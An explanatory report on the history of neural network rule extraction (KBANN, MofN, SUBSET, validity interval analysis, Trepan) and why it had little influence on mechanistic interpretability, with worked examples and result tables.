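# Why neural rule extraction barely shaped mechanistic interpretability

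## Two research traditions that try to read a trained neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set in training rather than instructions written by a person, so even the people who build one often cannot say how it reaches its answers. Two groups of researchers have worked on this problem. From the late 1980s, the first group developed rule extraction, which turns a trained network into symbolic rules, a decision tree or an automaton that describes what it does. From 2020, a second group took up mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by the internal mechanisms that produce its output. Many in this second group came from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, and they seem to have drawn little on the earlier work.

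### What a network computes, and why it is hard to read

A network consists of units, or neurons, and each unit holds a number called its activation. Input units take their activations from the data. Every other unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection that carries it, sums the products, and adds a number called its bias. A fixed function then converts the result into the unit's activation.

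Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Five inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, feed a single output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The output is 1 when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

and 0 otherwise. If only x₁ and x₂ are true, the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 and the output is 1. If x₅ is true as well, the sum falls to −3 and the output is 0. Craven lists three rules that cover every case in which the output is 1:

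- x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

The input x₄ has a weight of zero and appears nowhere in the list. The list can also be shortened to one line: the output is 1 exactly when x₁ is true and at least two of "x₂", "x₃" and "not x₅" hold. The second half is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions are true.

This kind of inspection doesn't work for larger networks. Five yes-or-no inputs allow 32 combinations, but thirty allow more than a billion. The networks Craven had in mind contained hundreds or thousands of weights and biases, and current language models contain billions. Most networks also have hidden units, which sit between input and output and combine several inputs at once. The effect of one input therefore depends on the values of others, and no single weight has a meaning of its own. The hidden units need not match anything a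 person would name, either. Craven points out that networks often learn a distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

### The taxonomy of 1995

Craven defines the task of rule extraction as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. By the middle of the 1990s there were enough methods to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explanation, and proposed a taxonomy with five criteria:

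- **Expressive power**: the form of the rules, such as plain if-then rules, M-of-N rules, or fuzzy rules with vague terms like "high" and "low".
- **Translucency**: how far the method looks inside the network.
- **Portability**: whether the method works on any network or needs a particular architecture or way of training.
- **Quality**: how accurate, faithful, consistent and comprehensible the rules are.
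- **Complexity**: how much computation the extraction takes.

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that surveys of rule extraction mainly sort methods by translucency, into three classes. A decompositional method reads rules from the weights and activations of individual units, then combines them into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. It usually has to assume that each unit is either on or off. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. For Craven's small network, it would submit some or all of the 32 inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to them. Eclectic methods mix the two. For example, the method in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) first analyses the weights to find which inputs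 an output depends on, then learns the rules from examples.

Zhou (2004) reports in *Rule Extraction* that a 1998 revision of the scheme added a fourth class, "compositional", mainly for methods that extract finite-state automata from recurrent networks. A finite-state automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols, and a recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. These methods did not fit the original classes because they look inside the network but do not write rules for one unit at a time.

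### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Two of the quality measures are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Zhou writes h for the true function, f_N for the network and f_R for the rules, and takes both probabilities over a set of test cases:

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

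fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

Suppose a network is tested on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 10 wrong. The rules extracted from it get 8 wrong, all of them cases that the network gets right. The rules are then 92% accurate, compared with the network's 90%. But they disagree with the network on 18 cases (its 10 errors and their own 8), so their fidelity is only 82%. If their 8 errors had been among the network's 10, their accuracy would still be 92%, but their fidelity would be 98%. Rules with perfect fidelity would repeat all 10 of the network's mistakes, so their accuracy would drop to 90%.

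Zhou concluded that the field had confused the goal of producing an accurate, readable classifier with the goal of understanding how the network works. People pursuing the first goal can ignore fidelity, because they use the network only as a tool for finding good rules. Those pursuing the second need fidelity and should not welcome rules that outperform the network. Zhou considered the first goal the main one in rule extraction. Mechanistic interpretability instead gives priority to understanding the network.

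Fidelity compares only outputs, so even a perfect score doesn't show how a network computes them. The one-line rule above agrees with Craven's network on all 32 inputs. It would agree equally well with a network that had three hidden units, one for each of the three longer rules, and an output unit that switched on whenever any of them did. The two networks compute the same function in different ways, but the rule has perfect fidelity to both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the traditions: rule extraction researchers often ask whether a compact program can summarise a network's behaviour, while mechanistic interpretability researchers ask which algorithm the network itself runs. This describes pedagogical methods fairly but fits decompositional ones less well, since they start from the weights.

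Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. These counts are easy to compare between methods, but they are only a proxy for what Craven asked for, a description that experts in the subject could understand.

### The vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability

The first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability dates from 2021, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the analysis deal with the network's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. A common intervention is ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what changes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no shared formal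 definition of a mechanistic description.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. Given the sequence "ABABA", the pair can find an earlier "A" and use the letter after it to help predict "B". Researchers call heads that do this induction heads.

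Single neurons are often poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For example, the activations of two neurons define a point on a plane, and three features can each have a direction on that plane, 120 degrees apart. As long as only one feature is present at a time, the position of the point shows which one it is. But neither neuron responds to only one feature, since each changes its activation for at least two of the three. Superposition clearly resembles the older idea of a distributed representation.

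### A name coined against saliency maps

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in March 2020. At that time interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that most affect a network's output. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, also write that before large pretrained models, "explanation" usually meant methods of this family. Doubts about saliency maps were growing, partly because some turned out to be insensitive to the network's parameters. Olah recalled in 2024 that a senior colleague at Google Brain had dismissed all interpretability because of saliency maps, and that the new name was meant to persuade such sceptics to reconsider. None of the recollections quoted in *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and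 Wiegreffe's (2024) history of the term, mention rule extraction.

The word has since spread well beyond circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses:

- **Narrow technical**: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical**: any research that describes a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural**: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, which they identify by how a paper's lead authors entered the field.
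- **Broad cultural**: all research on interpreting AI, and language models especially.

In the broad technical sense, decompositional rule extraction was already mechanistic interpretability decades before the name existed. Barez and colleagues take a similar view when they count the extraction of automata in the 1990s as part of the field's history. In the narrow cultural sense, none of the older work belongs to the field, and one can ask whether it influenced the people who do. From here on, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" to mean the aim of explaining a network by the internal mechanisms that produce its output, which is close to the narrow technical sense. "The mechanistic interpretability community" has the narrow cultural sense, and the dispute is about influence on that community.

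### Timeline

- **1988**: Gallant published a routine for extracting if-then rules from a simple network. Zhou treats it as the origin of the field.
- **1992**: Giles and colleagues extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks.
- **1993**: Towell and Shavlik published a method for extracting M-of-N rules.
- **1995**: The taxonomy of Andrews and colleagues appeared. In the same year Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, presented a method that works with intervals of activation values.
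- **1996**: Craven and Shavlik published Trepan, which queries a network to build a decision tree. NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on rule extraction.
- **2001**: D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reported very high fidelity between extracted rules and network. By then the field was past its peak: El Mekkaoui and colleagues found many papers from the 1990s, then a decline, and a revival only in recent years.
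- **2016–2018**: Computational linguists began to analyse neural language models, and in 2018 held the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Theirs is a third community, NLP interpretability.
- **2020**: Olah and colleagues opened the Circuits thread with work on image networks.
- **2021–2022**: The work moved to language models, with papers on transformer circuits, induction heads and superposition.
- **2023–2024**: Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, came into wide use and reached models with billions of parameters.
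- **2025**: Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for features in the small language model GPT-2. About 100 rules gave a good description of most of the features they examined.
- **2026**: *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* tied rules to individual neurons and tested the link by intervention.

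### The question

More than thirty years separate Gallant's routine from the Circuits thread, and explicit attempts to connect the two lines of work are recent. Rule extraction seems to have done little to shape mechanistic interpretability, and there are four main possible explanations. The first is that separate venues, funding and training kept safety researchers from encountering the older literature. The second is that the older methods had little to offer, because they suited small networks and summarised behaviour more than they explained it. The third is that rule extraction had lost its influence within machine learning before 2020, so newcomers of any background were unlikely to come across it. The fourth is that its ideas did reach mechanistic interpretability, but by other routes and under other names, so rule extraction had more influence than it appears to.

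## Rules read from the weights of individual units

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) fully describes MofN, a decompositional method that works out which combinations of inputs switch each unit on. The paper also tests MofN against the kind of search that earlier researchers had used.

Both methods assume that every unit in the trained network is either almost fully on, with an activation near 1, or almost fully off, with an activation near 0. Each link then carries its whole weight or nothing, so rules can be found by adding up weights. Towell and Shavlik considered this a mild restriction, since a small change to the usual activation function makes units almost binary. The methods also assume that training does not change what each unit means. Otherwise, a reader of the rules could see when a hidden unit switches on but would not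 know what it represents. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings usually stayed stable in the networks they examined, but they cited earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

### Building a network from known rules

Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system gives units a meaning to keep during training by first turning a set of roughly correct rules into a network. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes how each fact in the rules becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit, and each final conclusion an output unit.

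Take the rule "A if B and C and D and not E". KBANN creates a unit for A and gives a weight of 4 to the links from B, C and D, and −4 to the link from E. It sets the bias to (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions without a "not". Here P is 3, so the bias is 10. Towell and Shavlik subtract the bias from the weighted sum, whereas Craven adds it, so in their networks the bias is a threshold that the sum has to exceed. If all four conditions hold, the sum is 12, which is 2 above the threshold, and the activation is

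1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

If any one condition fails, the sum drops to 8 and the activation to about 0.12.

When a conclusion follows from any one of several facts, the weights stay at 4 and the bias falls to 2, so a single true fact is enough. When a conclusion follows from either of two longer rules, such as "1 and 2 and 3" or "4 and 5 and 6 and 7", KBANN creates a unit for each rule and another unit that switches on when either of them does. If all seven facts were linked directly to one unit, a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 would switch it on even though neither rule held.

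The network now gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN next adds inputs that an expert thinks relevant but the rules leave out, and it adds the missing links between neighbouring layers, each with a weight of zero. The user can also ask for extra hidden units. KBANN then shifts all the weights and biases by tiny random amounts and trains the network with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce errors. Training can strengthen a link that the rules lacked or weaken one that they included. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, recall that the error rate halved in an early test on a gene-finding problem. But the corrected knowledge is now spread across thousands of adjusted weights, and someone has to turn it back into rules.

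### SUBSET: searching for sufficient combinations

The direct approach is to look for every set of links strong enough to switch a unit on. Saito and Nakano (1988) did this for a medical diagnosis system. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented a related algorithm, KT, which finds rules both for and against a conclusion, and applied it to detecting wind shear. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline for MofN.

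Suppose that after training a unit A has links with weights of 2, 2, 2 and −2 from B, C, D and E, and a bias of 3. SUBSET first searches the positive links for sets whose weights add up to more than the bias. No single link is enough. B and C together give 4, which is enough unless E is also on, in which case the sum falls to 2. The rule therefore has to exclude E. The same holds for B with D and for C with D. If B, C and D are all on, the sum is 6, and E can only bring it down to 4, so this rule doesn't need to mention E at all. The search returns four rules for A:

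- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E
- B and C and D

These rules describe the unit exactly, but each uses three conditions from the same list of four, so a single M-of-N rule can replace them all: A is on when at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold. With weights of this size, KBANN would have set the bias to 5, and A would have required all four conditions. Training can loosen such a rule by lowering the bias to 3, so that any three conditions are enough.

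The larger problem is the amount of computation. A unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ subsets of links, so a unit with 20 links has more than a million. In one of the networks that Towell and Shavlik tested, a hidden unit could receive links from 228 inputs, which would give it 2²²⁸ subsets, a number with 69 digits.

Every practical version therefore has to restrict the search. Duch notes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that Saito and Nakano limited the number of conditions per rule and the depth of the search, and considered only conditions that occurred in the training data. Even with at most four conditions per rule, they extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of rules that SUBSET could find for each unit. A lower cap shortens the list of rules but makes it match the network less closely.

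### MofN: grouping links before reading them

MofN avoids most of this search by treating links with similar weights as interchangeable. If three conditions have the same weight, only the number of them that hold matters. M-of-N rules lose no expressive power, since they include ordinary "and" (M equal to N) and "or" (M equal to 1).

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from 1991, illustrate the method on a unit Z with seven incoming links, A to G, and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6.1, and the other four have weights close to 1.1. The algorithm has six steps:

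1. Cluster the links by weight. Each link starts in a group of its own, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, so that the links in the two groups have weights of exactly 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Eliminate groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on or off.
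4. Re-optimise the biases. The weights stay fixed while backpropagation adjusts only the biases, with a steeper activation function that makes the units more like switches.
5. Extract a rule from each unit. Here it is "Z if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) > 10.9".
6. Simplify the rule by removing the arithmetic where possible. One true condition gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the final rule is "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}".

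In the elimination step, MofN removes the four weak links because they can never change the outcome. Together they contribute at most 4.4. If only one of A, C and F is on, the sum can reach 10.5, which is still below 10.9. If two are on, the sum is already 12.2 without the weak links.

Most cases are less clear-cut, and for these MofN uses ablation. For each training example, it sets the input from each group of links to the unit to zero, one group at a time. If this switches the unit on or off, MofN marks the group as necessary. After going through all the examples, it deletes the unmarked groups. The 1991 version instead checked whether the network still classified the example correctly. The 1993 version checks the unit itself, so it tests a claim about one part of the mechanism.

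The zeroing test can fail when two groups are redundant. Suppose either group is enough to switch a unit on, and both are active in every training example in which the unit is on. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither is marked, and MofN deletes both. The test also covers only situations that occur in the training data, whereas the arithmetic check covers every possible input.

Simplification does not always produce a neat result. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a rule that holds when

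5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

MofN can rewrite this as three rules: 2 of {B, C, D, E}; or 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}; or X and Y and Z. If a rewrite would need more than five rules, MofN leaves the weighted sum as it is. MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

### Two experiments on DNA

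Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on DNA sequences, written as strings of the letters A, G, T and C. They chose two problems for which biologists had already written approximate rules.

The first task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA where a protein attaches to start reading a gene. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The network had four input units for each letter, or 228 in total. The biologists' 14 rules required exact matches to typical sequences, which few real promoters have, so they rejected all 106 examples and were right half the time.

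The other problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded material out of a gene. The network had to distinguish two kinds of junction from each other and from sequences with no junction. The researchers drew 1,000 of the 3,190 examples at random. The starting rules were right on 61% of the examples, mostly because they usually answered "neither".

For each problem they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, each time dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They compared MofN and SUBSET with C4.5, which learns decision trees from examples alone, and with LINUS and EITHER, which combine examples with existing rules.

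On promoters, the MofN rules made significantly fewer errors on unseen examples than the rules from any other method, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* puts the accuracy of Towell and Shavlik's 1991 promoter rules at 93–96%. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks were statistically indistinguishable, and SUBSET was much worse. The case for using a neural network to obtain rules therefore rests on the promoter problem, the smaller of the two.

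SUBSET also extracted far more rules than MofN, averaging 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN extracted fewer rules than the biologists had started with. It produced nine rules from one promoter network with about 3,000 links.

Towell and Shavlik admitted that these nine rules were "somewhat murky", and five of them were still weighted sums. But the rules did contain information about the biology. The original rules had required every letter in a sequence to match, while the extracted ones accepted partial matches. In one extracted rule, a T at a certain position counted towards the rule, while a C or a G there prevented it from holding. The network had also learned to ignore a set of original rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. EITHER dropped the same rules and LINUS seldom used them, so the cause was probably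 the data and not MofN.

A shortened set of SUBSET rules for the same network supports the idea behind MofN. Three of the rules combine the intermediate conclusions a with b, a with d, and b with d. Together they amount to "2 of {a, b, d}", a form SUBSET cannot write.

### When the network is wrong

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples and, unusually, reported it separately for cases in which the network was right and cases in which it was wrong:

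| Problem | Method | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters | MofN | 0.98 | 0.10 |

On splice junctions, the MofN rules agreed with the network on 93% of all examples, but almost all of that agreement was on examples the network got right. The three MofN figures together imply that the networks were right on roughly 97% of these examples. On the other 3%, the rules gave the network's answer less than a third of the time. On promoters, the rules matched only a tenth of the network's errors, and because that problem has only two possible answers, they were correct on the other nine-tenths. The figures for errors rest on far fewer cases than the others, but all four show the same pattern.

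Rules that mostly avoid the network's errors are useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but they reveal little about why the network fails. Zhou's distinction between these two goals of rule extraction applies directly to these results, which were published eleven years before he drew it.

Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules can be more accurate than the network because MofN reduces overfitting. A network overfits when it picks up accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere, and MofN removes some of these patterns by averaging the weights and deleting weak groups. In support, they noted that the rules performed almost as well on new examples as on training examples, while the networks showed a larger gap. In earlier tests the promoter rules had been more accurate than the networks, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers changed the training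 to reduce overfitting. They described rule extraction as an extreme form of pruning. If they were right, MofN improves on the network by leaving out part of what the network does.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true rules for promoters, so Towell and Shavlik also used two artificial problems, known as the MONK's problems, for which the correct rules are public. The data describe 432 imaginary figures by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the second problem, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of its features have a particular value. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary "and" rules with six conditions each. M-of-N rules can express it in one line, as "at least two of the six, and not at least three".

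The researchers damaged the correct rules, for example by deleting conditions or swapping in irrelevant ones, and built KBANN networks from the results. They then enlarged the training set step by step until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly.

In seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second problem, the network could not learn even its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the data, so wrong prior knowledge could be worse than none. In all but one of the versions that the networks did learn, MofN needed fewer examples than the network itself. It recovered the original rules in four of the five versions of the first problem, and the correct rules in every version of the second problem that it learned.

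These results show that MofN can find the right rules for a task, but they are weaker evidence that those rules describe the network. When the extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly and the network did not, the rules matched the task better than they matched the network.

### Matching weights to templates

In 1994, Alexander and Mozer proposed a quicker way of reading a unit. They worked out in advance the pattern of weights a unit would have if it computed a given M-of-N rule exactly, and called this pattern a template. With inputs coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, the template for "2 of {A, B, C}" has three weights equal to p and a bias of 0. If the trained weights are 4.8, 5.1 and 5.4, the best value of p is 5.1. The algorithm fits p for each template and chooses the template closest to the trained weights.

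A unit with 20 inputs could compute any of more than 46 billion M-of-N rules, but Alexander and Mozer showed that the algorithm has to examine only 110 templates with this coding. The remaining distance between the template and the weights also measures how well the rule fits the unit's mechanism, whereas fidelity compares only the answers that the rule and the unit give.

Alexander and Mozer objected that MofN required a lot of computation and a fixed set of training examples, and that weighted-sum rules were hard to reason about. For promoters, their own method produced a single rule, which required any five of 13 listed letters to be in place. It was right on 87.6% of unseen examples, compared with 94.2% for the network. The rule is much easier to read than Towell and Shavlik's nine, but it misses much of what the network had learned.

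### Networks without built-in meanings

MofN's main limit is that it needs a network built from rules. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged this in 1991, writing that networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. Such networks often learn distributed representations, and their hidden units have no labels. Saito and Nakano, who had no prior rules from which to name hidden units, wrote rules that went directly from inputs to outputs.

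If a KBANN network's starting rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may reuse an existing unit for it, making the unit's name misleading. To address this, Towell and Shavlik added spare hidden units. But those units start without names, so anyone reading the extracted rules has to work out what they stand for.

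## Rules found without relying on individual units

Sebastian Thrun argued in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (NIPS, 1994) that rules written for one unit at a time do not suit such networks, because a single hidden unit in them typically does not stand for a clear logical entity. The later complaint about polysemantic neurons is very similar.

Thrun argued that limiting rule extraction to networks built to suit it would exclude most existing networks. It would also discourage distributed representations, which many researchers credited with helping networks generalise to new cases.

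Thrun's own solution was to write rules only for the inputs and outputs of the whole network, not for hidden units. Craven and Shavlik soon did the same by a different method. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later met the same difficulty but looked for better internal units, such as features.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, assigns each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. It then narrows these intervals in two phases to check whether any set of activations could satisfy them all, given the network's weights.

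The forward phase works from a unit's inputs to its output. Take a unit with a net input (the weighted sum plus the bias) of 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, where x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest and highest possible net inputs are

4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.2

4 × 1 − 2 × 0 − 1 = 3

The usual activation function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ⁿᵉᵗ), turns these into about 0.77 and 0.95, so the unit's output is always above 0.76.

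The backward phase works from the output to the inputs. Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0 to 1, x₂ still lies between 0 and 0.5, and the output must be above 0.5. The net input must then be positive, so 4x₁ must exceed 1 + 2x₂, which is at least 1. The method can therefore raise the lower bound on x₁ from 0 to 0.25.

In a full layer, many such constraints apply at once. Thrun handled them with linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The activation function is not linear, but it always rises, so each interval on a unit's output corresponds to one interval on its net input. The method passes through the layers repeatedly in both directions, and it converges because the intervals never grow.

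Thrun used this procedure to prove rules by contradiction. Suppose the unit above is the network's output, and the network assigns an input to class C when the output is above 0.5. The proposed rule is "if x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ is at most 0.5, then the class is C". To test it, the method adds the opposite conclusion, that the output lies between 0 and 0.5. An output in that range requires a net input of 0 or less, but the forward phase has shown that the net input is at least 1.2. No input in the region can meet both conditions, so the rule holds for the whole region, which sampling could not prove because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

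The method never confirms a false rule, but it can fail to confirm a true one because it analyses each layer of weights separately. For example, two hidden units with identical weights always have the same activation, so an output unit that subtracts one from the other always receives 0. If both hidden units have intervals from 0.2 to 0.8, the method treats them as independent and allows any difference from −0.6 to 0.6. Craven noted that the method may therefore confirm only rules that are more specific than necessary.

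### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Validity interval analysis checks rules that another method must propose, and Thrun described two such methods. One starts with a very general rule, such as "everything is in C", and splits it into narrower rules whenever the proof fails. The other starts from a single example and widens the range allowed for each input in small steps as long as the proof succeeds.

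Thrun tried the second approach on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The arm stood on a table, and some combinations of joint angles would have made it hit the table. The rules had to separate safe combinations from unsafe ones.

Some of the rules were simple. One stated that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees. It needed only two of the ten possible bounds on the five angles, and it covered 17.1% of all joint configurations. But coverage grew slowly as the number of rules increased:

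| Rules extracted | Average share covered by each rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box in the space of joint angles, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Boxes near the boundary have to be small, and no finite number of them can match the curve exactly.

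Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that were both accurate and compact, writing that "Neural networks are their own best description". The robot arm is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the height of the arm's tip follows from a short trigonometric formula. The task had a compact description, but not one that could be written as a short list of intervals. Thrun acknowledged that a more powerful rule language was desirable.

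### Extraction as a learning problem

Searching for rules takes a lot of computation even when every input is either true or false. As Craven points out, a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, or almost 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. The learning algorithm tries to learn the function that the network computes. It isn't limited to a fixed set of examples, as an ordinary learning algorithm is, because the network can label as many new ones as it needs. They found this more efficient than conventional search.

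According to Craven, the 1994 method used subset queries, which test whether every input in a region belongs to a given class. Answering one amounts to testing a rule, and for a network with hidden units this takes something like validity interval analysis. Their next method, Trepan, used membership queries, which it answered by running the network on a single input to get its class. Membership queries take less computation and work on almost any model, but they only sample the model's behavior and don't provide proofs as Thrun's method did.

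### How Trepan builds a tree

Trepan produces a decision tree, which sorts inputs by applying a test at each internal node and assigns a class at each leaf. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published in 1996, describe the algorithm:

1. Run the network on all the training examples and replace their original labels with the network's answers.
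2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf whose expansion could most improve the tree's fidelity.
4. Generate extra inputs that would reach this leaf, and label them with the network.
5. Find the test that best separates the classes, and extend it to an M-of-N test if that helps.
6. Create a new leaf for each outcome of the test, and return to step 3.

For step 3, Trepan scores each node n by

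f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A node that receives 40% of inputs and has a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and has a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first. The most important distinctions therefore tend to come early, and the user can stop at any size and still have a complete tree.

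Step 4 solves a familiar problem with decision trees. Each test divides the training examples among more branches, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the lower tests from very little data. Trepan adds new examples so that every node has enough, which meant at least 1,000 in the 1996 experiments. It draws the new inputs from a model of how often each value occurs in the training data.

In step 5, Trepan starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time. With each addition, it can keep M the same, turning "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}", or raise M by one, turning "2 of {a, b, c}" into "3 of {a, b, c, d}". A node remains a leaf once Trepan has established with sufficient confidence that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. In the 1996 experiments, the tree also stopped growing at 15 internal nodes.

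### Trepan's results

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in a larger data set than Towell and Shavlik's, finding stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they trained C4.5 trees directly on the data. All the percentages come from test examples:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 nodes | Trepan nodes |
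|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. So training a network and extracting a tree from it gave a more accurate tree than learning one directly from the same data. The node counts make Trepan's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, since one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. When measured by the number of conditions, its trees were much smaller than C4.5's only for protein coding.

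These figures can also be used to calculate what share of the networks' mistakes the trees reproduced. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases. There were only two classes, so one of them was right each time they disagreed. The network was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so the network alone was right on 8.65% of cases and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network's error rate was 9.4%, so both were wrong on 3.75% of cases. The tree therefore repeated about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives nearly 60% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. MofN's rules had matched only 10% of the network's errors on promoters, although on a smaller data set and on training examples. Trepan's trees seem to have predicted a network's errors better than MofN's rules did, at least on some problems.

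Craven's thesis also applied Trepan to networks that other researchers had trained without rule extraction in mind. One controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building and outperformed the best hand-designed methods. Trepan approximated the network's choice between stopping and continuing with a tree that had four internal nodes. The tree agreed with the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements came when the network's ratings for the two actions were almost equal.

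A second network used 69 inputs to predict whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The tree Trepan extracted from it had five internal nodes. The tree was right on 60.6% of the test days and the network on 61.6%, but their predictions agreed only about 80% of the time. Growing the tree further did not help. Craven attributed the disagreement to the network's predictions clustering around zero, where small fluctuations often changed the predicted direction. Simulated trading based on the tree still produced profits and losses close to those from the network.

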